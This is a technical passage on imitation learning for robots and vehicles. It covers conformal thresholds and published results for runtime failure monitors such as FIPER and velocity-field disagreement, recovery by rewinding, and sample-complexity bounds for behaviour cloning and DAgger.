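Suppose the car fails on 0.1 per cent of dry drives and 5 per cent of wet ones. If a tenth of the test drives are wet, its overall failure rate is 0.59 per cent, and a long enough test will show that the rate is below 1 per cent. In a winter when six drives in ten are wet, the same car, working as it did in a properly run test, will fail on 3.04 per cent of drives.

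Engineers can allow for a change in the mix of weather if they know what it will be. In this example, wet drives are six times as common in winter as in the test and dry drives are less common, so the winter failure rate is at most six times the test rate. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the winter rate is below 1 per cent, the engineers need 1,796 test drives without a failure. They can instead run 368 drives in each kind of weather. If none fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that both rates are below 1 per cent, whatever the mix. Neither approach covers snow if no test drive included it.

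Real policies can be very sensitive to such changes. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a policy that succeeded in 79 per cent of rollouts on simulated household tasks. Its success rate fell to 64 per cent when they changed the layout of the objects, to 34 per cent when they changed the camera, and to 6 per cent when they changed the wording of the instructions.

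### Setting an alarm threshold

A failure rate doesn't reveal which drive is about to go wrong. A runtime monitor tries to, by computing a score at every step, such as an ensemble's disagreement, and raising an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues found their handover threshold by causing failures in a simulator. *Conformal prediction* needs only successful rollouts, which makes it more practical for real robots:

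1. Record M successful rollouts of the finished policy.
2. Reduce each rollout to its highest score at any step.
3. Sort these M numbers and take the one at rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the threshold, where δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms.

If a new successful rollout is comparable to the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the sorted list. With M = 99 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th number, and five of the 100 places are above it. The chance that a successful rollout triggers a false alarm at any point is therefore at most 5 per cent.

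The "+ 1" accounts for the new rollout's own place in the ranking, which matters most when M is small. The highest usable threshold is the largest recorded score, and a new rollout exceeds it with probability 1/(M + 1). That probability first falls to 5 per cent at M = 19. With 18 rollouts, the formula gives a rank of 19, but there are only 18 scores, so no threshold can guarantee the 5 per cent level. With ten rollouts, the lowest level available is 9.1 per cent.

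Even 19 rollouts give a weak guarantee, because the 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have recorded. An unlucky set may contain only unusually calm drives. With 19 rollouts, the threshold in use has a 38 per cent chance of a false-alarm rate above 5 per cent, and a 14 per cent chance of a rate above 10 per cent. The engineers need 59 rollouts to be 95 per cent confident that their particular threshold keeps the rate at or below 5 per cent, the same number that Brown and Niekum's method needs for a bound on the 0.95-VaR.

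### Missed failures

A monitor can satisfy a bound on false alarms and still miss every failure, simply by never raising an alarm. A monitor that relies on disagreement within an ensemble also misses any error that all the networks share. Bounding missed failures in the same way would require a set of failed rollouts that resemble future failures.

Most monitors can miss failures in which the robot's movements are familiar. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, give the example of a robot that grasps the wrong item or does the steps of a task in the wrong order. Their monitor tracks each object in the scene and compares the objects' paths and relative motion with the demonstrations. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, against 0.22 and 0.33 for the best alternative. The monitor only works with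 rigid objects that a camera can tell apart.

### Unfamiliar views and uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for diffusion and flow-matching policies. Policies often handle unfamiliar views well, so FIPER raises an alarm only when the view is unfamiliar and the actions are also uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns the policy's internal summary of its observations into a list of numbers. The second learns from successful rollouts to predict those numbers. It predicts them well for familiar observations and usually badly for others, so FIPER uses its error as the unfamiliarity score, called RND-OE.

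To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 action sequences from the policy, sorts the predicted positions of the robot's hand into bins, and computes an entropy score called ACE, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in each bin. Entropy handles the parked lorry better than variance does. A policy that steers −1 or +1 with equal probability has a variance of 1 and an entropy of 1 bit. An uncertain policy that spreads its actions evenly over eight bins between −1 and +1 has a variance of about 0.33 but an entropy of 3 bits.

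FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window, so a single odd frame is less likely to trigger it. The tests used three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and Push-T) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). Each simulated task had 50 calibration rollouts, and each real one had ten. Many test rollouts included changes such as blocks of a different size.

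The comparison included four earlier scores. PCA-kmeans measures how far an observation is from clusters of familiar ones, and logpZO estimates how probable an observation is under a model of successful rollouts. RND-A applies the two-network idea to actions, while STAC checks whether successive action plans agree where they overlap. The table averages the published results over the five tasks. Alarm times are given as a share of the maximum rollout length and cover only the failures that a monitor detected.

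| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 99% | 76% | 9% |
| logpZO | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| RND-A | 43% | 20% | 34% |
| STAC | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| RND-OE alone | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| ACE alone | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| FIPER | 91% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. It scored 78 per cent, against 69 per cent for logpZO, but raised twice as many false alarms. In a delivery service where one drive in 100 fails, FIPER's rates would produce about nine correct alarms and nearly 350 false ones in every 1,000 drives. Its results varied a lot between tasks. It detected 75 per cent of failures in sorting and all of them in the two real tasks, which had only 20 test rollouts each. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 7 per cent with the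 chair to 56 per cent on Push-T.

The false-alarm rate of 35 per cent is far above the targets, which ranged from 1 to 10 per cent. One reason is that the best-performing threshold treats each moment separately and ignores how many moments in a rollout could trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues state that their proof doesn't cover this threshold. The two thresholds that the proof does cover had false-alarm rates of 16 and 13 per cent, which still exceed the targets, probably because many successful test rollouts took place in conditions missing from the calibration set. These thresholds also detected only 72 and 59 per cent of failures, and raised the alarm almost halfway through the rollout.

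The researchers also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on the test tasks, for both FIPER and the methods they compared it with. An engineer with no recorded failures couldn't do this. The timing measure shows how far through a rollout the alarm came, such as 30 per cent, but not how much time was left before anything went wrong.

### Disagreement between two copies of a policy

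The 2026 paper by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues studies *generalist* policies, which start from a large vision-language or video model and learn many tasks. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), compares two trained copies of a flow-matching policy. VFD follows the first copy's path from random noise to an action and compares the two copies' learned velocities, v₁ and v₂, along the way:

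VFD = average of Σ (s/(1 − s)) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖² · Δs.

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (the finished action), Δs is the step size, and the average is over random starting points. The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about a nearly finished action counts far more than disagreement early on. Römer and colleagues prove that, with exact velocities and infinitely small steps, the sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

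This means harmless choices don't raise VFD. If both copies have learned that the car can pass the lorry on either side, they predict the same velocities and VFD is close to 0. Comparing one sampled action from each copy would often show a large disagreement, because one action might pass on the left and the other on the right.

The tests covered Push-T, ten simulated household tasks with changes such as new lighting, and three tasks on a real robot arm with unfamiliar objects in the background.

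| Test | Rollouts | Policy's success rate | Balanced accuracy of VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 200 | 20% | 64% |
| Household tasks | 1,800 | 49% | 79% |
| Real arm | 152 | 56% | 73% |

VFD's average balanced accuracy was 72 per cent, 8 points above that of logpZO, the best alternative. It raised false alarms in 19 per cent of successful rollouts, against 42 per cent for logpZO and 46 per cent for RND-OE. These figures imply that VFD missed about 37 per cent of failures and logpZO about 30 per cent, so VFD's advantage comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. Its score on a measure that rewards early warnings implies that the average alarm came at a little under 40 per cent of the length of the longest rollout. Using four copies instead of two raised its accuracy on the real arm from 73 to 78 per cent.

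The two studies report different results for the other monitors. The false-alarm rate of logpZO was 16 per cent in the first and 42 per cent in the second. ACE was the most accurate single score in the first study, but in the second, ACE and STAC had balanced accuracies between 43 and 54 per cent on the real arm, where guessing would give 50. Each study's own method also ranked first. An engineer should therefore test a monitor on her own robot before relying on either ranking.

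### When rollouts are not comparable

The conformal bound assumes that the calibration rollouts and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that each was equally likely to be the new one. Independent runs of one unchanged policy under the same conditions satisfy this. But if the engineers calibrate in summer, autumn leaves may raise the score on every drive and set off constant alarms. Fog could be worse. If it makes all camera images look alike, it may lower the scores and prevent alarms that should sound.

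Research papers often break the assumption too. The household tests of VFD used calibration rollouts without any of the changes in the test rollouts. Robot-WATCHDOG sets its threshold using expert demonstrations, which may differ from a policy's own successes. FIPER trains RND-OE on the same rollouts it uses to set the threshold. The network makes smaller errors on those rollouts, so the threshold may be too low for new ones.

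Some papers also leave out the correction for small samples. Rolland and colleagues say they use the uncorrected quantile and treat the resulting level as approximate. The VFD tests used a plain 0.9 quantile, with ten calibration rollouts per task on the real arm. The corrected rule would select the largest of the ten scores. If the plain quantile selects the ninth, the expected false-alarm rate is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, instead of the intended 10 per cent. With 20 rollouts, as in the simulated tests, the expected rate is about 14 per cent.

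One remedy is to include likely changes in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions to the rollouts used to train and calibrate a failure detector, which learns from both successes and failures. On a real robot arm running the policy π0, the additions raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. But a detector that always predicted failure scored 0.73 on the same test, because F1 doesn't count correctly recognised successes. With a second policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report better separation of successes from failures, but they don't claim that the added rollouts restore exchangeability.

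Another remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 method, conformalized interactive imitation learning, does this for a robot whose expert may change how she performs the task. The robot keeps an estimated upper limit, q, on the difference between its action and hers. Whenever she provides an action, the robot raises q if the difference was larger than q and lowers it slightly otherwise. With a target error rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.1, q rises by 0.09 or falls by 0.01, so it stays level only if about one difference in ten exceeds it. If the expert changes her approach, the differences grow, q rises, and the robot asks for help more often. Since she answers only some of the time, the method divides each adjustment by the probability of getting an answer. It does not assume exchangeable data, but it controls only the long-run average error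 rate, so q can be much too low just after the expert changes her approach.

### Returning to an earlier state

An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond safely. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) has the robot return to an earlier stage of the task and try again. Before use, a vision-language model identifies good restart points in the demonstration videos, such as just after the hand has closed on an object. During a task, the robot keeps track of the last restart point it passed. After an alarm, it moves back to that position, discards its old plan and starts again from there.

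The alarm compares each new action plan with the one from a moment earlier. A large difference suggests that something unexpected has happened. The threshold is the 99.9th percentile of the scores of all individual frames in ten successful rollouts, which limits false alarms per frame, not per rollout. If frames were independent, a 20-second task at 30 frames per second, or 600 frames, would set off an alarm in 45 per cent of successful rollouts. But neighbouring frames are very similar, and over six two-armed tasks the alarm detected 92 per cent of failures with a false-alarm rate of only 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold to the 95th percentile reduced balanced accuracy from 95 per cent to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing.

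Zheng and colleagues ran each task 20 times with each version. In the disturbed runs, a person interfered until part of the task visibly failed.

| Version | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Another detector, same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Same detector, rewinding only until the alarm stops | 66.7% | 20.8% |

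Where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector it used. Rewinding until the alarm stopped helped little because it left the robot on the path that had led to the failure. Rewind-IL did worst at folding a towel, where the detector caught only half the failures. Its plans vary more on this task even when nothing is wrong.

Returning to a checkpoint restores the robot's position but doesn't undo changes to its surroundings, such as a broken cup. Zheng and colleagues list checking the scene before a retry as future work. Their robot also moves straight back to the checkpoint, which is safe only when nothing is in the way and wouldn't work for a car that has taken a wrong turn onto a motorway.

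### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

When safe recovery is impossible, it is better to restrict the policy before it acts. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) assumes that engineers already have a safe policy and want to replace it with a more effective one. The method limits how much more likely the new policy can be than the safe one to take any given action, and it sets this limit using data from the safe policy.

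Suppose the car now takes a shortcut on 2 per cent of deliveries, and one shortcut in ten leads to a traffic violation, while the main road never does. A new policy would take the shortcut 60 per cent of the time, so each recorded shortcut counts 30 times as much. The estimated violation rate is 0.02 × 0.1 × 30, or 6 per cent. If the owner accepts a violation rate of up to 2 per cent, the car can take the shortcut on at most 20 per cent of deliveries, ten times as often as now.

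These estimates contain sampling error, so choosing the most ambitious policy that looks safe would favour policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low. The method therefore starts near the safe policy, adds a safety margin to each estimate, and stops before the first candidate whose estimate plus margin exceeds the accepted risk. Prinster and colleagues prove that this controls the expected loss with a finite amount of data. They tested their methods on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on robots.

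The guarantee holds only if the environment stays the same, and it applies to average loss, so rare disasters can still occur. Long tasks are also difficult, because the ratios multiply along a sequence of actions. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely than the safe one to take each action in a run of 100, it is nearly 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole run, so the safe policy's recordings will contain few runs like it.

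## What the methods cost in demonstrations, expert time and computation

The *sample complexity* of a method is the number of samples it needs to reach a given error. In imitation learning, a sample may be a driver's whole journey, one answer from an expert, a step the novice takes on a real road, or a reward function a program draws in a few milliseconds. Two methods with the same sample complexity can therefore require very different amounts of expert time and computation.

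### Who pays for what

In the table, "labels" are actions or answers that an expert supplies while the novice trains, and "runs" are the novice's own practice in the world or a simulator. Offline transitions are logs of the kind MILO uses.

| Method family | Demonstrations | Labels in training | Runs in training | Offline transitions | Reward samples | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
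| Value-at-risk bounds | Few | No | No, but needs a model or simulator | No | Yes | Only Bayesian REX |
| Requests based on risk (ActiveVaR) | Few at first | In risky states | No, but needs a model or simulator | No | Yes, after every answer | No |
| Caution across rewards (BROIL) | Few | No | Only PG-BROIL | No | Yes | No |
| Caution across runs (RAIL, RS-GAIL) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kernel models | Few | Only MMD queries | Only MMD queries | No | No | No |
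| Finding or cleaning conflicts | Yes | Quality scores, in some | No | No | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes | At every step | Yes | No | No | No |
| DAgger with a handover rule | Yes | At some or all steps | Yes | No | No | No |
| Penalty on policy disagreement (DRIL) | Few | No | Up to 20 million steps | No | No | No |
| Penalty on model disagreement (MILO) | Few | No | No | About a million | No | No |
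| Failure counts and monitors | In some | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column includes only the runs the method itself needs. Measuring a policy's failure rate requires additional test runs, and ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes at least 299 of them.

A method with a "no" in one column often needs more of something in another. DRIL saves the expert's time by training in the environment for millions of steps, and MILO avoids those steps only if there is already a large log that covers what the expert does. The value-at-risk bounds need fewer demonstrations because they make a strong assumption about the demonstrator. This let Brown and Niekum compare a bound from one demonstration with an older guarantee that required 23,146. The bounds also need computation, and for a video game a single reward sample can take more than ten hours if the sampler has to plan.

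### An expert with a different rule at every step

Theorists have mostly studied the first column. Rajaraman and colleagues assume a finite set of |S| states, a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, and an expert who may follow a different rule at each step. A recording of the expert in a given state at step 5 therefore gives no evidence about what she would do in that state at step 6.

With N demonstrations from a deterministic expert, cloning has an expected loss of the order of |S|H²/N. At any one step, the chance that the expert is in a state that no recording visited at that step is at most of the order of |S|/N. Over H steps, the chance of meeting such a state is up to |S|H/N, and a learner that meets one can lose up to H units, so multiplying the two gives the bound. This matches the proven lower limit for any learner. That limit holds even if the learner can query the expert,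 because it can still meet a state later that it never reached in training. If the expert acts partly at random, the bound grows only by a factor of log N.

The rate improves if the learner knows the exact transition probabilities and the expert is deterministic. The paper's algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. For the remaining states, it tries to find actions that make its own runs through them resemble those in the second half. Its loss is at most on the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N, so doubling the horizon multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for the same loss by about 2.8 instead of 4.

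The 2020 paper left open whether a better algorithm could make the growth linear. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proved that none can, because with three or more states the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as H^(3/2)/N. It also showed that MIMIC-MD runs efficiently, which had been in doubt because the algorithm optimises polynomials of degree H.

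These bounds are stated in terms of the number of demonstrations, while Ross and Bagnell's εH² is stated in terms of an error rate, and the two can lead to very different conclusions. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a policy cloned from a single demonstration performs as well as the expert on the three-state problem that Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth.

### One rule for the whole journey

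Most real policies are a single network that applies the same rule at every step. For a deterministic expert and a finite class of policies Π that contains the expert, Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a loss of at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest possible total reward. The horizon appears only through R and Π. If each step can earn one unit, R is H and the loss grows linearly.

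The improvement comes from looking at whole runs. The older argument multiplied the mistakes per step by the damage each could do later. Foster and colleagues instead bound the loss by R times the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's anywhere in a run. The learner and the expert are in the same states until their actions first differ, so this probability is the same whether one follows the learner's runs or the expert's, and covariate shift does not increase it.

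This agrees with the quadratic bound. If the expert has a separate rule for each step, the number of possible policies multiplies with every step, so log|Π| is proportional to H and contributes the second factor of H.

### Doubling the horizon

Suppose a navigation program has to choose one of four directions at each of 100 junctions. There are 4^100 possible policies with one rule, and 4^(100H) with a separate rule for each step. The program can earn one unit per step, and the engineers want a loss of at most 10 units on a 100-step journey, with 95 per cent confidence. Foster and colleagues' formula then gives these numbers of demonstrations:

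| Expert's policy | 100 steps, loss of 10 | 200 steps, loss of 10 | 200 steps, loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule throughout | 11,386 | 22,771 | 11,386 |
| A separate rule for each step | 1.11 million | 4.44 million | 2.22 million |

If the total loss allowed is fixed, doubling the horizon doubles the number of demonstrations needed under the linear rate and quadruples it under the quadratic rate. The last column instead allows a loss of 10 per cent of the reward, and under the linear rate a longer horizon then needs no extra demonstrations. The claim that cloning does not depend on the horizon usually refers to this second case.

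The expert's time rises faster than either rate because each demonstration is also twice as long. To keep the total loss fixed, she has to drive four times as many steps under the linear rate and eight times as many under the quadratic rate.

All these figures are enough for a guarantee, but a real learner may need far fewer, since similar junctions often call for similar choices. Longer tasks may also require a more complex policy, which the table doesn't account for. When Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to close brackets in the right order, its loss rose with the length of the sequence, even though one network handled every step. They attribute the rise to policy complexity, and found that the size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of that complexity, also increased with length.

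### Random and noisy experts

Imitation needs more demonstrations when the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues' bound for dense rewards then becomes H√(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and the number needed for a fixed total loss grows with H² even when the same rule applies at every step. Querying the expert doesn't avoid this in the worst case. The number grows linearly with H if no single action can change the later return by more than a fixed amount.

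Rajaraman and colleagues report a better rate for random experts, with loss falling roughly as 1/N, but it holds only on average over datasets and for problems with a small table of states. Foster and colleagues show that no method can guarantee such a rate with even a constant probability, and they doubt that it extends beyond tabular problems.

An expert may also know the right action but report it unreliably. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, to come within ε of the clean expert's performance, a learner can need at least

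ηH / (512(1 − η)²ε²)

runs with the noisy expert, where η is the noise level, and that this holds even with online access. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies this minimum by about two and a half.

*Learning When to Stop* protects against changed conditions by letting the learner abandon a run if the dynamics have shifted. The loss and the rate of stopping both fall as √(log|Π|/n), which again means that halving the error takes four times the data. With random experts, the labelled data must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, or eightfold for each halving of the error ε, even in tasks that last a single step.

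### Counting answers instead of journeys

According to Foster and colleagues, DAgger has no general advantage over cloning when the policy applies the same rule at every step. But they count runs, so a DAgger run in which the expert labels 100 states counts the same as a 100-step demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead. Its DAgger variant, STAGGER, uses one expert label per round and provably needs fewer labels than cloning when the expert can easily recover from a mistake. In simulated control tasks, it beat cloning as long as an interactive label took only modestly more expert effort than a recorded one. Another version starts from demonstrations, which spares the expert from labelling the aimless behaviour of an untrained policy.

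STAGGER needs fewer labels but uses more of the novice's runs for each one, a tradeoff that makes sense in a simulator but not on a public road.

Queries save far more on some problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first choice is very hard to predict, but the second step can correct any mistake. Cloning has to learn the difficult choice, whereas DAgger needs only a few runs to learn the correction. In another example, one state reveals the expert's entire policy, but the expert never visits it. A learner that goes there and queries the expert will finish almost at once, while DAgger gains nothing because it does not explore deliberately. Foster and colleagues call both examples somewhat contrived.

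Rajaraman and colleagues found that querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's linear guarantee, which depends on mistakes being recoverable, because their worst case includes mistakes after which the learner earns no more reward in that episode.

### When actions are continuous

A learner can't match a steering angle exactly, so its actions differ from the expert's in practically every run. Foster and colleagues' bound is then R, the most that any policy could lose, which is correct but uninformative. This happens even when the learner is very accurate, as in a simple case from Simchowitz and colleagues where its average error is only about 1/n after n recordings.

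The important factor is whether the system magnifies small differences. Suppose a car is x metres off its line, and its next offset is either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, where u is the correction. The learner doesn't know which. If it always applies u = kx, each step multiplies the offset by k + 1.05 in the first case and by k − 1.05 in the second. No value of k makes both factors smaller than 1.05 in size, so in the worse case an error of 1 millimetre grows to at least 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

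A policy that alternates between u = −1.05x and u = 1.05x avoids this. One of the two corrections is right, so the error disappears within two steps, after slightly more than doubling at worst. This policy depends on time as well as position, so it falls outside the class of simple policies that the theorem covers. The theorem uses more dimensions so that the system also damps disturbances when left alone.

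Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for smooth policies with no such tricks, the error in use over H steps can be at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε_n, up to a ceiling, where ε_n is the error that a good learner achieves on the expert's own states after n demonstrations. If ε_n falls as 1/n and the target error is below the ceiling, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the minimum number of demonstrations by about 130. If the system is unstable without the expert's corrections, the factor can be 2^H, and no kind of policy learned from recordings alone avoids it.

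These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also had continuous actions and a deterministic expert, but its loss did not grow with the horizon. An engineer may find it hard to tell which case applies. On Simchowitz and colleagues' difficult system, plain cloning did worse than random actions. Its error when run rose during training while its error on held-out recordings fell, so someone watching only the held-out error would conclude that training was going well.

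### Remedies and what they cost

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is to add noise during some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert corrects the deviations most likely to grow. The expert must be willing to be pushed off course, which is easier to arrange with a robot arm than with a car near a hazard. Goyal likewise concludes that engineers should use perturbations to train recovery explicitly, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably produce it.

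The other remedy is action chunking. It requires no extra data, but the system must be stable without feedback. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* compares the rates of error growth in a different theoretical setting. If a policy sees only the current state, its error can grow as 2^H over H steps. Chunks of k actions limit the growth to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k), if the policy fits the demonstrator over the whole chunk. This is still exponential, but much slower when chunks are long. Over 16 steps, the first expression equals 65,536, and the second equals 81 for chunks of eight.

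A third approach is to make the actions discrete. Many recent robot policies sort actions into bins so that a language-model architecture can predict them. Simchowitz and colleagues warned that the rounding error can compound exponentially. But Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that a small change in state only slightly changes the chance of a noticeably different action. The part of the loss that comes from limited data follows the same rates as in Foster and colleagues' analysis.

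With 256 equal bins for steering between −1 and 1, for example, rounding changes an action by at most 0.004. If the effect of each change shrinks by a tenth at every step, the total deviation stays below about 0.04, no matter how long the journey is. Finer bins would reduce this error, but more demonstrations would not.

Cao and Xie's result is compatible with the exponential one because it uses a different smoothness condition. They show that ordinary smoothness, where the action changes at most in proportion to the change in state, still allows exponential growth. The choice of bins also matters, because a learned set of representative actions can have a small rounding error on the expert's data and still violate the condition. Evenly spaced bins behave better. Cao and Xie also propose adding a dynamics model, which removes the need for a smooth policy.

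### Human experts and programs

Few of these costs were measured with people. Foster and colleagues used trained networks as experts throughout. Programs or trained policies also supplied the demonstrations or labels in the main tests of SafeDAgger, DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger, DRIL and MILO. In *To Distill or Decide?*, DAgger did best on every task with deterministic dynamics and converged faster than reinforcement learning, but its expert was also a program, which can label every step without fatigue.

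There is less evidence from people, and it mostly counts demonstrations or laps, as with Valletta and colleagues' robot arm, Heidersberger and colleagues' driving game and DAgger's original racing test. Hoque and colleagues' supervision study and Kobayashi's scooping experiment come closer to measuring effort. But neither measures how much effort an interactive label takes compared with a recorded one, which determines whether a method like STAGGER is worth using.

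Results from simulated experts can understate the resources a method needs, because people label less accurately when they aren't in control, and noise raises the number of runs required. They can also overstate them, as in Trinh and colleagues' study, where people needed far fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers.
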